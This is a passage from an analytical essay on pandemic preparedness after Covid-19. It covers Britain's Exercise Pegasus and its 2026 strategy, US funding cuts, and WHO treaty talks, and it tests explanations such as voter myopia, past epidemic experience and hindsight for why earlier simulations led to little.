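Johns Hopkins had itself pointed out the resemblance. Two days before the Center's denial, Global Health NOW, the news service of the university's school of public health, published *What to Watch for in the Coronavirus Outbreak* (2020). The article cited Event 201 to explain why the virus's appearance in several countries had not entirely surprised the Center's researchers. The Center's web pages on Clade X and Event 201 now open with a notice that the scenarios and the figures behind them were fictional.

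## What a real pandemic changed, 2021 to 2026

When WHO ended the global emergency in May 2023, the official death toll from Covid-19 was seven million, and estimates of excess deaths reached 28 million (Cullinan, 2026, *As Global Pandemic Approach Flounders, Experts Offer Blueprint To Protect All Citizens*). If films and exercises had failed mainly because they weren't real, Covid-19 should have led to lasting preparedness. Britain has come closer to that than the United States.

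### Exercise Pegasus

Britain's first large response to the lessons of Covid-19 was another exercise, Exercise Pegasus, held in autumn 2025. It followed from Hallett's recommendation to hold regular national exercises. Dalton (2025), the health minister who reported on it to Parliament, called it the largest pandemic simulation in British history. The scenario involved a new enterovirus from a fictional island. Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or sudden paralysis.

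The exercise had three stages: emergence on 18 September, containment on 9 October and mitigation on 30 October. Starting at emergence corrected a serious fault in Exercise Cygnus, which had begun too late for players to practise stopping the spread. The choice of virus also helped, since players couldn't simply follow the old influenza plan or repeat what they had done in 2020.

Every government department took part, along with the devolved governments and local resilience forums. A government spokeswoman told the House of Lords that each phase had involved 6,000 professionals, more than six times as many people as Cygnus. The organisers also reached 2,000 members of the public through 16 focus groups and four surveys (Hansard, 2026).

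In the same debate Baroness Finn, a Conservative, pointed out that the exercise took place on separate days with weeks of rest in between, whereas a real pandemic exhausts the people managing it. The spokeswoman replied that exercises were partly about making sure people knew each other and processes were in place. That is a reasonable aim, but it does not answer Finn's point, because an exercise held on three separate days cannot test whether a laboratory or a local council can keep going for 18 months.

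Lord Scriven, a Liberal Democrat, raised a problem closer to those of the earlier exercises. Local forums had told him that they now understood their roles better but lacked the money to keep the staff they had trained for Pegasus. The MJ's *Pandemic pandemonium* reported that feedback from the 17 forums in Solaris, a tabletop rehearsal for Pegasus, had already mentioned inconsistent guidance and "resource challenges". The spokeswoman cited £460 million of long-term investment in health and hoped any remaining questions about the forums' funding would come after tests of a new protocol in March.

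### The report due in winter 2026

Hallett wanted governments to publish a report on every civil emergency exercise within three months of its end, and an action plan within six, unless national security prevented it. Live play in Pegasus finished on 5 November 2025, so a report on those three phases would have been due by 5 February 2026. The government instead promised a full report in winter 2026, which would be almost ten months late by Hallett's standard even if it came out at the start of December. In early December it had apparently still not been published.

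The government could have published a report on the exercise's first three phases in February and added a chapter on recovery later. Those phases covered the decisions that officials would need to make soonest in a new outbreak. The government can argue that the exercise had not finished, because it had planned a fourth phase, on recovery, for summer 2026. If that phase ended by the end of August, the three-month deadline fell at the end of November, and a report in early winter would be only slightly late.

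Ministers did use some of the findings before then, putting early results from Pegasus into a national strategy less than five months after live play ended. By comparison, Public Health England took nine months to complete its report on Cygnus, and the public waited four years for the official release. The spokeswoman also promised one major national exercise a year, with published findings.

Officials have tried to keep past lessons from being forgotten. The Cabinet Office's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations* (2025) gives the public a dashboard that tracks progress on Hallett's recommendations, whereas the equivalent table for Cygnus became public only through her inquiry. In Scotland, officials planned a "cold case" review of old debriefing reports to check whether anyone had completed the work, according to the Scottish Government's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* (2026). Such checks could have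 caught the unfinished actions from Exercise Alice, but someone would still have needed the authority and money to complete them.

### The strategy of March 2026

On 25 March 2026 the UK government published its *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy*, which covers different kinds of disease and replaced the 2011 influenza strategy. Its principles apply to the whole UK, while its detailed actions are for England and run to 2030.

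On the same day, the UK government (2026) described changes to how it would run an emergency, including a draft concept of operations for each catastrophic risk. A separate guide, updated in April 2025, recommends one Cabinet committee for strategy and another for operations. The need for a concept of operations had been the first main lesson of Cygnus in 2016, but officials drafted one only after Covid-19 and a public inquiry.

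The UK government's new Pandemic Strategy comes with around £1 billion for health protection during the current spending review period. *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published* lists better access to vaccines and treatments, better surveillance and a greater ability to offer tests to the whole population. Population-wide testing was missing from every exercise before Covid-19, so its inclusion is good evidence that the government learned the need for it from the pandemic itself.

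For a population of about 69 million, £1 billion comes to roughly £14.50 each, spread over several years. The commitment is modest compared with emergency spending: it is less than 3% of the £37 billion two-year budget for NHS Test and Trace, which the government had to build during the pandemic. That doesn't show that £1 billion is too little, because preparing a testing system should cost far less than running one.

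The Faculty of Public Health's *FPH Policy Response to the DHSC Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* (2026) welcomed the strategy's emphasis on surveillance, equity and coordination but called for several areas to be strengthened. In November the House of Lords National Resilience Committee was harsher about the country's readiness for emergencies of every kind. Its report, *Are we ready?* (2026), concluded that "the Government appears complacent and the UK is underprepared". It found dozens of committees, strategies and plans that did not link up. It also reported that Britain's last antibiotic factory had closed in 2025, leaving the country dependent on imports.

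The committee's verdict gives reason to doubt that a country with a new strategy, a guide and a dashboard is ready. It is not a direct judgement on the pandemic strategy, because the committee was looking at war, cyberattacks and power cuts as well as disease. Hallett had criticised officials for producing documents instead of infrastructure before Covid-19. The existence and scale of the new testing capacity will be a better measure of the strategy than its publication.

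### The American plan without the money

In September 2021 President Joe Biden's science and national security advisers proposed spending $65.3 billion over seven to ten years, about nine times what Bush had requested for pandemic flu in 2005. They compared the effort to the Apollo programme. Medical countermeasures again took the largest share, with $24.2 billion for vaccines, $11.8 billion for treatments and $5 billion for tests. Together these made up 63% of the total, compared with 87% in Bush's plan. The new plan also covered early warning and public health laboratories.

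Congress did not fund it. In March 2022 Biden asked for even more, $88.2 billion over five years, and Congress did not approve that either. The emergency was still recent, and more Americans had died of Covid-19 in 2021 than in 2020. But Congress had by then spent trillions of dollars on the pandemic and its economic effects, and many Republicans wanted an account of that money before approving more. Congress also never created the national commission on Covid-19 that some of its members had proposed, so the United States had no equivalent of Hallett's inquiry to keep pressing for changes.

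Congress made one change that players in Clade X had called for. In December 2022 it passed a law creating the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy in the White House. The office opened in 2023 under Paul Friedrichs, a doctor and retired Air Force general. Bolton had been able to dissolve its predecessor in 2018 because that team existed only at the president's discretion. The law should have protected the new office from being dissolved the same way.

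The law that created the office could not make a president use it. After Donald Trump returned to power in January 2025, American news organisations reported that the office had lost nearly all its staff. Without them, it could do little to coordinate the agencies. Congress had already missed its deadline for renewing the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act, and some of the Act's powers had lapsed in September 2023.

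### Cancelled grants and vaccine contracts

In March 2025 the federal health department tried to take back about $11.4 billion in Covid-era grants, mostly to state and local health departments. It said it would no longer spend money on "a non-existent pandemic that Americans moved on from years ago". States replied that the money was also paying for laboratories, disease surveillance and vaccination against other infections. A group of states sued, and a federal judge blocked the cuts in those states.

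The states had used the money to repair basic services that their ordinary grants didn't cover, as they had done with earlier emergency money. Congress had provided it for an emergency that had ended, as the department said, but cutting off the money without a replacement meant losing some of the staff and equipment that would be useful in the next outbreak.

The vaccine cuts went further because they affected products meant for future pandemics. In May 2025 the department cancelled awards worth $766 million to Moderna, mainly for a vaccine against H5N1 bird flu. The virus was spreading among American dairy cattle and had infected about 70 people in the country. In August the department announced that BARDA, the agency that funds the development of medical countermeasures, would wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million. These vaccines carry genetic instructions that the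 body uses to make a piece of the virus, so manufacturers can adapt them quickly once they know the virus's sequence.

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, argued that mRNA vaccines did not protect effectively against infections of the upper airways such as Covid-19 and flu. He said the department would move the money to broader vaccines that kept working as viruses mutated. Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the National Institutes of Health, gave another reason, saying the technology had failed to win the public's trust.

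Critics answered that the vaccines had prevented a great many deaths even though recipients could still catch the virus. They also worried about how quickly vaccines could be made, since most flu vaccine is still produced in eggs, which takes about six months. Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist at the University of Minnesota, called the August decision the most dangerous he had seen in 50 years in public health.

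Kennedy had a point about infection, since protection against it faded within months, and a broader vaccine would be valuable. These are reasons to fund both approaches until the new one works. Bhattacharya's concern about trust is more serious, because a vaccine that people refuse does little good, as the smallpox campaign of 2003 showed. But people may judge the risk differently when a deadlier virus is spreading, and a government that has stopped development will have no mRNA vaccine ready.

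The two main preparedness grants changed less dramatically. In the 2025 fiscal year, Congress provided about $735 million for health departments and $305 million for hospitals. The table compares these amounts with the last grants before Covid-19, in millions of dollars, and uses the US consumer price index to adjust for inflation.

| Grant | 2019 | 2025 | 2025 in 2019 prices | Change after inflation |
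|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health departments | 675 | 735 | about 585 | −13% |
| Hospitals | 265 | 305 | about 240 | −9% |

Five years after a pandemic that killed more than a million Americans, both grants bought less than they had before it. The administration's 2026 budget proposal would have ended them, on the grounds that states could do this work better. That argument is weakest for small states, which can't easily maintain laboratories and reserves for an emergency that may not come for decades.

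### The Pandemic Agreement

In response to Covid-19, WHO's members began negotiating a treaty in December 2021 and adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. It is legally binding on countries that ratify it, but members left out the most disputed part, an annex on Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS). No country can sign or ratify the agreement until the annex is complete, and the agreement then needs 60 ratifications to take effect.

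Under the annex, countries that find a dangerous pathogen would quickly share samples and genetic data, and in return manufacturers that used them would share the resulting vaccines, drugs and tests. Under the main agreement, participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO access to 20% of their output during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation. This addresses the vaccine hoarding that players acted out in Atlantic Storm in 2005 and that rich countries practised in 2021.

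Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, describes two competing designs for sharing samples and data from the negotiations in July 2026. Under the African countries' design, the countries that supply samples and raw data would keep control of them, and users would accept binding obligations before gaining access. The European Union's design would connect existing laboratories and databases under common rules, with different conditions for different users. Both designs would give each sample a permanent identifier for tracing where it came from and who had used it.

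African negotiators fear that companies will get the data at once and share the benefits only when it suits them. More than 80 countries proposed standard contracts in December 2025 to prevent this. The EU and other industrialised countries answer that full obligations from the earliest stage of research would slow the work, burden small companies and encourage others to avoid the system. Fast access does matter. After scientists in China posted the Covid-19 virus's sequence in January 2020, companies were designing vaccines within days. But countries have less reason to share so quickly if they expect nothing in return.

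In May 2026 WHO's members gave themselves another year to agree on the annex to the Pandemic Agreement. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that they were still divided when talks resumed on 2 November. The WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) confirmed afterwards that they aimed to finish in time for the May 2027 assembly. Even if they succeed, no country will be able to sign the agreement until more than seven years after Covid-19 began.

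The United States is unlikely to be among them. On his first day back in office, Trump ordered the country to withdraw from WHO and the treaty talks. In the order, he blamed WHO for mishandling Covid-19, failing to reform and yielding to political influence, and complained that the United States paid too much. The withdrawal took effect in January 2026. WHO had serious failings in 2020, but by leaving, the United States lost its vote on reforms and weakened its links to the network that tracks new strains of flu.

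American objections also prevented consensus on a weaker document, a non-binding UN declaration on pandemics. Countries were due to agree on it at a UN meeting on 25 September 2026, but the United States objected to "divisive ideologies" in the text and to its references to the annex. The General Assembly adopted the declaration on 12 October by 153 votes to three, with the United States, Israel and Argentina against, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts pandemic declaration, but not by consensus* (2026).

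The meeting took place while the Democratic Republic of the Congo was facing the fastest-growing Ebola outbreak on record. But wars, disasters and artificial intelligence had taken most of the leaders' attention, according to ABC News's *UN tries to build momentum on pandemic preparedness* (2026).

### How long the effect lasted

Covid-19 changed pandemic preparedness more than any earlier film or exercise. It led to a binding international agreement, a pandemic office established by law and a British plan to test the whole population. No drama had led to any of these. The comparison is imperfect because governments also had far more evidence in 2021 about what had gone wrong, though that should have made it easier for them to act.

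In the United States, political support for preparedness was strongest for a little under three years, from the first emergency laws of March 2020 to the end of 2022. The White House pandemic office opened in 2023 and worked as intended for about a year and a half. Much of the emergency money lasted until 2025, a little longer than the Ebola money Congress approved in 2014 had. Some improvements remained after that funding ended, including a national system for finding viruses in sewage, but the basic preparedness grants had lost value.

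Britain's effort has lasted longer, and much of it came late. The largest exercise took place more than five years after the first lockdown, and the new strategy followed the next spring. The inquiry probably helped, because it reported in stages and ministers had to answer each report in public. Most of the promised capacity is due by 2030, so it is too early to know whether another spending review will cut the funding.

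Covid-19 also turned many people against the measures meant to control it, which no exercise could have done. Lockdowns, school closures and vaccine mandates left lasting anger. The pandemic gave preparedness determined opponents as well as supporters, and by 2025 some critics of the measures were running American health agencies.

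## Why so little followed: the explanations tested

Covid-19 killed more than a million Americans, yet the country's preparedness grants still lost value afterwards. So the films and exercises can't have changed so little merely because their deaths were imaginary. Researchers and officials offer other explanations, including that voters may not reward prevention, governments may learn only from their own disasters, exercises may direct money to the threats they depict, and leaders may fail to use what their countries already have. The warnings may also look clearer now than they did at the time.

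### What voters reward

Prevention requires spending money now, and if it works, the harm never happens. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether American voters give politicians any credit for it. They matched federal spending and disaster damage with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in the country's 3,141 counties. They classed programmes such as payments to farmers who had lost crops as relief, and programmes such as flood control and earthquake planning as preparedness. From 1985 to 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, about 16 to 1.

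Let V be the share of a county's vote that went to the president's party. In simplified form, their model was:

V = county effect + year effect + β₁ × damage + β₂ × relief + β₃ × preparedness + β₄ × previous V + error

The county effect controls for whatever stays constant in a county, and the year effect controls for nationwide changes from year to year, so the estimates come from changes within counties. Damage and spending are measured as the logarithm of dollars per person over the three years before the election.

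In the fuller version of the model, the coefficient on relief spending (β₂) was 0.454 (standard error 0.133). If relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party could expect to gain about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there. At that rate, one extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. The coefficient on preparedness spending was −0.136 (standard error 0.104), which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

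Voters rewarded only relief the government paid directly to people. Money for clearing debris, for instance, won no votes. Larger preparedness projects did no better than small ones, and neither did projects a president had started and finished in a single term.

Healy and Malhotra also estimated what preparedness was worth. In their data, 1% more preparedness spending over two election cycles cut the damage in the next cycle by 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so the saving was about $49.4 million. One per cent of the preparedness spending was $6.7 million, so each dollar saved $7.37 within four years. A flood wall keeps working after that, but it wears out, and the money could have earned interest elsewhere. They assumed 4% a year for interest and 6% for wear, or 17% and 26% over four years:

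total saving per dollar = 7.37 / (1.17 × 1.26 − 1) ≈ $15

Other researchers often quote the $15, but it is a rough estimate. The standard error on the 0.105% is 0.042, which gives a 95% range of about $1.60 to $13 per cycle, or very roughly $3 to $27 in total. Even the low end would be a good return. The $15 is also an average, and Healy and Malhotra expected the next dollar to return less because governments tend to fund the most urgent projects first.

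The study is a limited guide to pandemics because the spending it examined was on floods, storms, fires and earthquakes. The only health programme on the list was an emergency fund at the federal health department, and Healy and Malhotra counted it as relief, although the hospital preparedness grants later came out of the same fund. Counties that had voted for the president's party also got more relief, about 1.8% more for each extra percentage point of the vote. The model adjusts for the previous vote, but favoured counties might still have swung further towards the president for reasons other than the relief.

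### Voters who know about the spending

Healy and Malhotra concluded that voters seemed interested only in disaster relief, not prevention. The main challenge to this conclusion is *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024), for which Gilens, Mendelberg and Short asked people directly. In 2021 they surveyed 2,932 American adults about natural and public health disasters. Asked whether the government should put prevention or relief first, 69% chose prevention and 20% chose relief. Majorities of Republicans, Trump voters and people with little trust in government also chose prevention.

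The survey tested support for imaginary governors seeking re-election. Some had raised taxes and cut other programmes to spend more on prevention or relief, while others had declined to spend more. Spending more on prevention raised support for a governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief did. The share of people who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 points for prevention and 1.5 points for relief.

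Survey answers may not match how people vote, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. They found 11 general-election referendums since 1990 in which state legislatures had asked voters to approve measures solely for disaster prevention. Voters approved nine of them (82%), compared with 75% of all general-election referendums from state legislatures over a similar period. Eleven referendums are too few to show that prevention is especially popular, but voters plainly didn't reject it. In a second survey, in 2023, support for more prevention spending had fallen by 6.6 points on a 100-point scale, but people still put prevention first, for epidemics as well as natural disasters, so the earlier survey result was not just a product of Covid-19.

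*Prevention or relief?* (2026) reports a similar result from an experiment in which Americans read about a town at risk of flooding and supported relief no more than prevention. In a survey for *Ready When the Big One Comes?* (Bechtel and Mannino, 2021), people had to divide $100 million between the two. As Gilens and colleagues point out, the median person gave 48% to preparedness, a far larger share than the government gives.

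The two sets of findings are easier to reconcile once we consider what people knew. Healy and Malhotra measured how people voted based on whatever they knew, and few people know what their county spends on flood control, whereas Gilens and colleagues told people what the governor had done.

Voters may also reward preparedness less than relief because they doubt it will work. In *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?*, Hartmann (2023) ran an experiment in southern Malawi, where floods come almost every year. He asked people to choose between imaginary candidates for parliament, varying at random what each had done about floods and whether it had worked. People rewarded efforts at relief more than efforts at preparedness, but they valued the two about equally when they learned that the efforts had worked.

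This evidence suggests that it is hard to win votes with pandemic preparedness. Voters may see a dam hold back a flood within ten years, but hardly any of them can check a contact-tracing team, which may wait decades for a pandemic. In Britain, voters couldn't have rewarded or punished anyone for the work that followed Exercise Cygnus, because the government kept the report on the exercise secret.

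Politicians may also misjudge the public. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a summary of research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, reports that legislators typically think voters care more about help after a disaster than about preparing for one. If so, some politicians neglect prevention because they underestimate voters' support for it.

So voters gave politicians little reason to prepare, mostly because they couldn't see the preparation or its results. This helps explain why Congress let the preparedness grants shrink. It explains less well why British officials, who are not elected, stopped work on the lessons of Cygnus. It also doesn't explain why governments preferred vaccines to health departments, when neither won votes.

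### Taiwan, South Korea and Ontario

In Scientific American, J. Stephen Morrison, the health policy specialist who doubted that simulations could move politicians, wondered whether people have to live through an epidemic before they prepare for one. Taiwan is the best evidence for this view. SARS reached Taiwan in 2003 and killed between 70 and 181 people, depending on the count. According to *Enhancing Data Linkage to Break the Chain of COVID-19 Spread*, some infected travellers concealed where they had been to escape quarantine. The government then mapped out an emergency network and rehearsed it every year.

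*Lessons learned from Taiwan's response to the COVID-19 pandemic* recounts how a health officer monitoring social media quickly spotted the news from China when Covid-19 appeared. Taiwan's government linked travel records to its health insurance database so doctors could see which patients had been abroad. *Policy Decisions and Use of Information Technology to Fight Coronavirus Disease, Taiwan* adds that memories of SARS made people more willing to accept the restrictions. By 30 November 2020, Taiwan had recorded 679 cases and seven deaths.

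Some of this began before SARS. *Learning From Each Other in the Management of Natural Disaster and COVID-19* describes how Taiwan merged its disease control bodies into one agency in 1999 under a new law, a year after a large enterovirus outbreak. Taiwan, too, cut its spending on pandemic influenza by more than half in 2008, but it kept the agency, the law and the yearly rehearsals.

South Korea learned from MERS, which infected 186 people and killed 38 in its 2015 outbreak. The virus spread mainly through hospitals, which the government at first refused to name. Afterwards, lawmakers allowed health officials to trace contacts through phone and bank card records, and regulators gained the power to authorise new tests in an emergency.

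South Korea also held one of the few exercises with a clear practical result. On 17 December 2019, its disease control agency ran a tabletop exercise about a family who had returned from China with an unexplained pneumonia. Reuters reported in March 2020 that the specialists had worked out how to identify an unknown coronavirus and used the method when the real one arrived a few weeks later. The players worked for the agency that would do the testing, and the laboratories and legal powers already existed, so they needed only a procedure, which a tabletop exercise can produce. The account dates from a time when the agency was receiving worldwide praise, so it may slightly overstate the exercise's value.

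Ontario learned the same lesson as Taiwan in the same year and then lost much of it. SARS killed 44 people in the Toronto area. An independent commission spent several years investigating the failures, and the province bought about 55 million N95 masks, according to Global News' *Coronavirus* (2020). But the province provided no budget for managing them.

In 2017 Ontario's auditor general reported that more than 80% of the pallets in the province's stockpile had expired. The health ministry had begun destroying the contents without replacing them. When Covid-19 arrived, every N95 in the stockpile was out of date, and the ministry received more than 1,600 requests for protective equipment in six weeks (Office of the Auditor General of Ontario, *Personal Protective Equipment Supply*, 2021). The auditor also found that the province advised hospitals and clinics to keep four weeks' supply of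 their own but never required anyone to check. The pandemic plan, which officials were supposed to update every year, dated from 2013.

The federal government did no better. It threw away two million expired N95s only months before the pandemic, according to the Saskatchewan radio station CJME. Federal auditors had warned in 2010 and 2013 of serious problems with the national stockpile.

Covid-19 then pushed Ontario to buy far more protective equipment than it distributed. CP24's *Ontario wrote off $1.4 billion of personal protective equipment, auditor finds* (2025) describes contracts from 2020 and 2021 that committed the province to buying 188 million surgical masks a year. In the latest year it distributed 39 million. It also bought 25 million N95s and distributed 5.5 million.

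Someone has to use stockpiled masks before they expire, or the government throws them away. The largest stock that a government can keep without waste is therefore:

largest stock = masks used per year × shelf life in years

Ontario bought 55 million masks after SARS. They had a shelf life of about five years, so the province would have had to get 11 million used each year to avoid waste. At the recent rate of 5.5 million a year, it could keep only 27.5 million in date. It could raise that limit by supplying hospitals from the stockpile, but only 2% of the stockpile's items go to hospitals.

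*Enhancing Data Linkage to Break the Chain of COVID-19 Spread* suggests that countries with more than 100 SARS cases and a fatality rate above 10% did well against Covid-19. But experience of an epidemic was not enough. Canada meets both conditions, with about 250 SARS cases and 44 deaths, yet around 12,000 Canadians had died of Covid-19 by the end of November 2020.

Experience of SARS wasn't essential either. New Zealand had at most one probable SARS case and no SARS deaths, yet it lost only about 25 people to Covid-19 in 2020. Like Taiwan, it is an island and could close its borders easily, so comparing either with Ontario is somewhat unfair. Taiwan also had special reason to stay alert because it is close to China, many people travel between the two, and it doesn't belong to WHO.

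Living through a disaster does not seem to reliably make individuals support preparedness either. Bechtel and Mannino asked 2,618 Americans whether a natural disaster had affected their households in the past ten years, and checked which disasters had struck their counties. Neither measure predicted support for preparedness, but general patience did, as did information about a project's cost and effectiveness.

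Healy and Malhotra give an example of how fast concern can fade. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees and pumps among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008 only 2% called flood protection their top concern. (The questions differed slightly, so the real fall was probably smaller.)

The most useful difference between these places is what they did while people still cared. Ontario bought goods that expired within a few years and left nobody the money to replace them. Taiwan and South Korea changed laws and agencies, and Taiwan also made officials practise every year.

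### Money for products

Another explanation is that the exercises did lead to spending, but only on the problems they depicted. Dark Winter was about smallpox and a shortage of vaccine, and the United States bought enough smallpox vaccine for everyone in the country.

Andrew Lakoff makes a broader argument of this kind in *Unprepared*. Planners use scenarios to rehearse an emergency that has never happened, find gaps such as a missing drug, a broken chain of command or an empty warehouse, and set about filling them. This method directs attention to the emergency and away from slower problems, such as poor living conditions and weak ordinary health services, which greatly affect who dies. Bourrier and Deml summarise two further difficulties from the end of his book. Planners can never finish, because there is always another possible emergency. They also design a standard response for places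 that differ enormously, and a country with weak basic services can't respond strongly however good the plan is.

American spending fits part of this explanation. The table shows how much Congress provided in 2019 for the main federal programmes that prepared for biological attacks and epidemics, excluding laboratory research.

| Programme | What it pays for | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Project BioShield | Buying new vaccines and drugs | 735 |
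| Strategic National Stockpile | Storing drugs, vaccines and equipment | 610 |
| BARDA | Developing vaccines, drugs and tests | 562 |
| Health department grants | Staff, laboratories and planning | 675 |
| Hospital grants | Planning and training | 265 |

About two-thirds of the total went on products and the other third on people and organisations. State and local health departments and hospitals had received a similar share, 37%, of the federal health department's bioterrorism money in 2002, and public health infrastructure had received 36% in 1999, before Dark Winter. The categories don't match exactly, but Dark Winter doesn't seem to have changed the balance much.

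The exercises also showed many gaps that nobody paid to fill, such as hospital beds in Global Tempest, social care in Cygnus and masks in Crimson Contagion. If funding simply followed the scenarios, some of it should have gone to these gaps.

Spending on anthrax also fits the theory poorly. In 2021 the New York Times reported that anthrax vaccine from one company, Emergent BioSolutions, had taken up nearly half the stockpile's budget for most of the previous decade. Dark Winter, Atlantic Storm and Clade X were not about anthrax. A real attack had put anthrax on the list in 2001, and Emergent, which depended on the government, lobbied to keep it there.

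The explanation fits better if modified to say that exercises led to funding when someone was ready to sell a product that would fill the gap. A vaccine has a manufacturer, a price and a delivery date, so Congress can pay for it in one emergency bill, whereas a laboratory technician needs a salary every year. Smallpox and flu vaccines both fit this pattern. Masks are a partial exception, since their makers asked for new orders after swine flu, but the stockpile's managers gave priority to products with no other buyer.

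Lakoff's point about ordinary health services also holds up. No American exercise led to a lasting increase in local health department staff, even when the players had asked for one.

### The country ranked first

The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, suggested a different problem. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation in Washington, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security produced it with the research arm of the Economist group. Researchers answered 140 questions about each of 195 countries, covering outbreak prevention, detection and response, health systems, compliance with international rules, and political and other risks. The average score was about 40 out of 100. The United States came first with 83.5, South Korea ninth, New Zealand 35th and Vietnam 50th.

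Trump held up a copy of the ranking at a White House briefing on 26 February 2020 and told reporters, "We're rated number one". If the ranking was right, the United States had the capacity and its leaders didn't use it. Beth Cameron, who had run the White House pandemic office under Obama, said in Scientific American that the country had the right tools but "we aren't choosing to use them". Scott Dowell of the Gates Foundation, who had spent 21 years at the CDC, said the places that had done well had "early, decisive action by their government leaders".

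In an early study, Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020) found that the index didn't predict how well rich countries responded. In another, *Rethinking pandemic preparation*, Aitken, Chin and colleagues (2020) found that countries with higher scores had more recorded cases and deaths.

Those results were partly an artefact, because countries with high scores tend to have older populations and more complete records of deaths. As an invented example, suppose the virus infects 10% of the population in each of two countries, and kills 5% of the infected people over 65 and 0.1% of the rest. In the first country, 20% of people are over 65 and officials record every death. In the second, 5% are over 65 and officials record a third of the deaths.

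| | Deaths per 100,000 | Recorded deaths per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Older country, full records | 108 | 108 |
| Younger country, poor records | 34.5 | 11.5 |

The older country seems to have done nine times worse, although both controlled the virus equally well.

Later studies tried to correct for this and reached different conclusions. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, 2022) examined 177 countries up to September 2021. After adjusting for age and other factors, it still found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either infections or the share of infected people who died. Countries where people trusted their government and one another did have fewer infections.

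Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023) used excess deaths, which include deaths that officials never recorded as Covid-19. They divided each country's excess deaths by the number it would have had if people of each age had died at the same rate as in a reference country. On this measure, countries with higher preparedness scores did better, but the United States did far worse than its score suggested.

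That is the fairest comparison for the index, but it isn't conclusive. The link appeared with one set of estimates of excess deaths but not with those from WHO or The Economist. Some of the researchers also came from organisations that had produced the index. High scores may well have helped, but less than one would expect from a ranking of countries by preparedness.

The index was also poor at detecting the faults that mattered. Its researchers relied on public information, and in October 2019 the report on Cygnus and the draft report on Crimson Contagion were still secret. An index can record that a country has a plan, but having a plan is little evidence that it works. The index did identify some American weaknesses, ranking the country 175th for access to health care, but readers could not see them in the total score.

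The claim that the United States had the tools and didn't use them is true of some tools. In late January 2020, laboratories in Washington state, New York and California were already checking tests for the virus, including one that German researchers had designed and WHO had shared. These tests went unused because the FDA wasn't ready to authorise them and the CDC insisted that laboratories use its own test. No president had ordered the agencies to hold them back. The failure to offer a national plan for contact tracing was more clearly a matter of leadership.

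Other tools didn't exist. No leader could have handed out masks that were missing from the stockpile because they had never been replaced. Britain had no system for mass testing, whoever was prime minister. Better leadership would have saved many lives in both countries, but it couldn't have supplied the equipment they lacked in March 2020.

### Hindsight

A sceptic could reply that there is nothing to explain. On this view, people remember Event 201 because a coronavirus pandemic followed it, and have forgotten the many warnings that came to nothing. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 how strong the effect of hindsight can be. He gave people accounts of obscure events, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas, and told some of them the outcome. Those people rated that outcome as more likely than others did, and thought they would have predicted it.

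The exercises give the sceptic some support. Of nine well-known ones between 1998 and 2019, three were about smallpox or a virus like it (Richard Clarke's secret exercise, Dark Winter and Atlantic Storm), three were about influenza (Global Tempest, Cygnus and Crimson Contagion), and one, Clade X, was about an engineered virus. Only Alice and Event 201 were about a coronavirus. An official who had studied the other seven would have had good reason to buy smallpox vaccine and flu drugs, which were useless against Covid-19 in 2020.

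Waiting also usually works. If a pandemic on the scale of 1918 has a 1% chance of striking in any year, the chance of at least one in ten years is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

A government that did nothing to prepare for a pandemic over a decade would suffer no consequences about nine times in ten. That doesn't make it a good decision, just as it isn't wise to leave a house uninsured because it hasn't burned down. Preparedness would have needed to prevent no more than 7.5% of the expected losses to pay for itself, according to estimates made before Covid-19.

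The hindsight objection is weakest for masks, laboratories and contact tracers. A country needs those in nearly every scenario the planners used, so nobody had to guess which virus would come. Written warnings about them also date from before the pandemic, so hindsight can't have distorted them. Ontario's auditor reported the expired masks in 2017. The Obama administration asked for money to replace its own in 2011. British officials recorded in their minutes that they were short of staff for pandemic work.

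Another part of the objection, that successful preparedness may go unnoticed, is harder to answer. Public Health England contained an imported case of MERS in 2018, and few people remember it because no outbreak followed. The search for what followed from the exercises is therefore biased towards failures. Some of what followed was also very useful. BARDA, which Congress set up in 2006, managed much of the American spending on Covid-19 vaccines, and regulators used emergency powers that dated from 2004. "So little followed" is too harsh a verdict on vaccines, but about right for testing, tracing and masks.

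### Telling the explanations apart

Several of these explanations fit together as a sequence. After a disaster, people care about preparedness for a few years, and politicians can win credit for acting. They tend to buy products because that is quick. Later the products expire or the grants shrink, and few voters notice. This sequence fits Ontario's masks and the American stockpile, and much of it fits the Ebola money. Taiwan avoided it partly by rehearsing every year.

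Two competing explanations are that voters don't care about prevention and that they don't know about it. Better publicity might help only if the second is true. The surveys so far show what people say, and Healy and Malhotra's results show how they voted without that publicity, but neither shows whether politicians would behave differently if they knew what their constituents think. Researchers could test that by telling a random selection of legislators and then following their votes on preparedness budgets.

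Comparing Canada's provinces would help to judge the effect of experience, because Ontario had most of the country's SARS deaths while others had hardly any cases. If the provinces with few cases let their masks expire at the same rate as Ontario did, SARS would seem to have made little lasting difference to stockpiles. If they never bought any masks, SARS would at least have led Ontario to start stockpiling.

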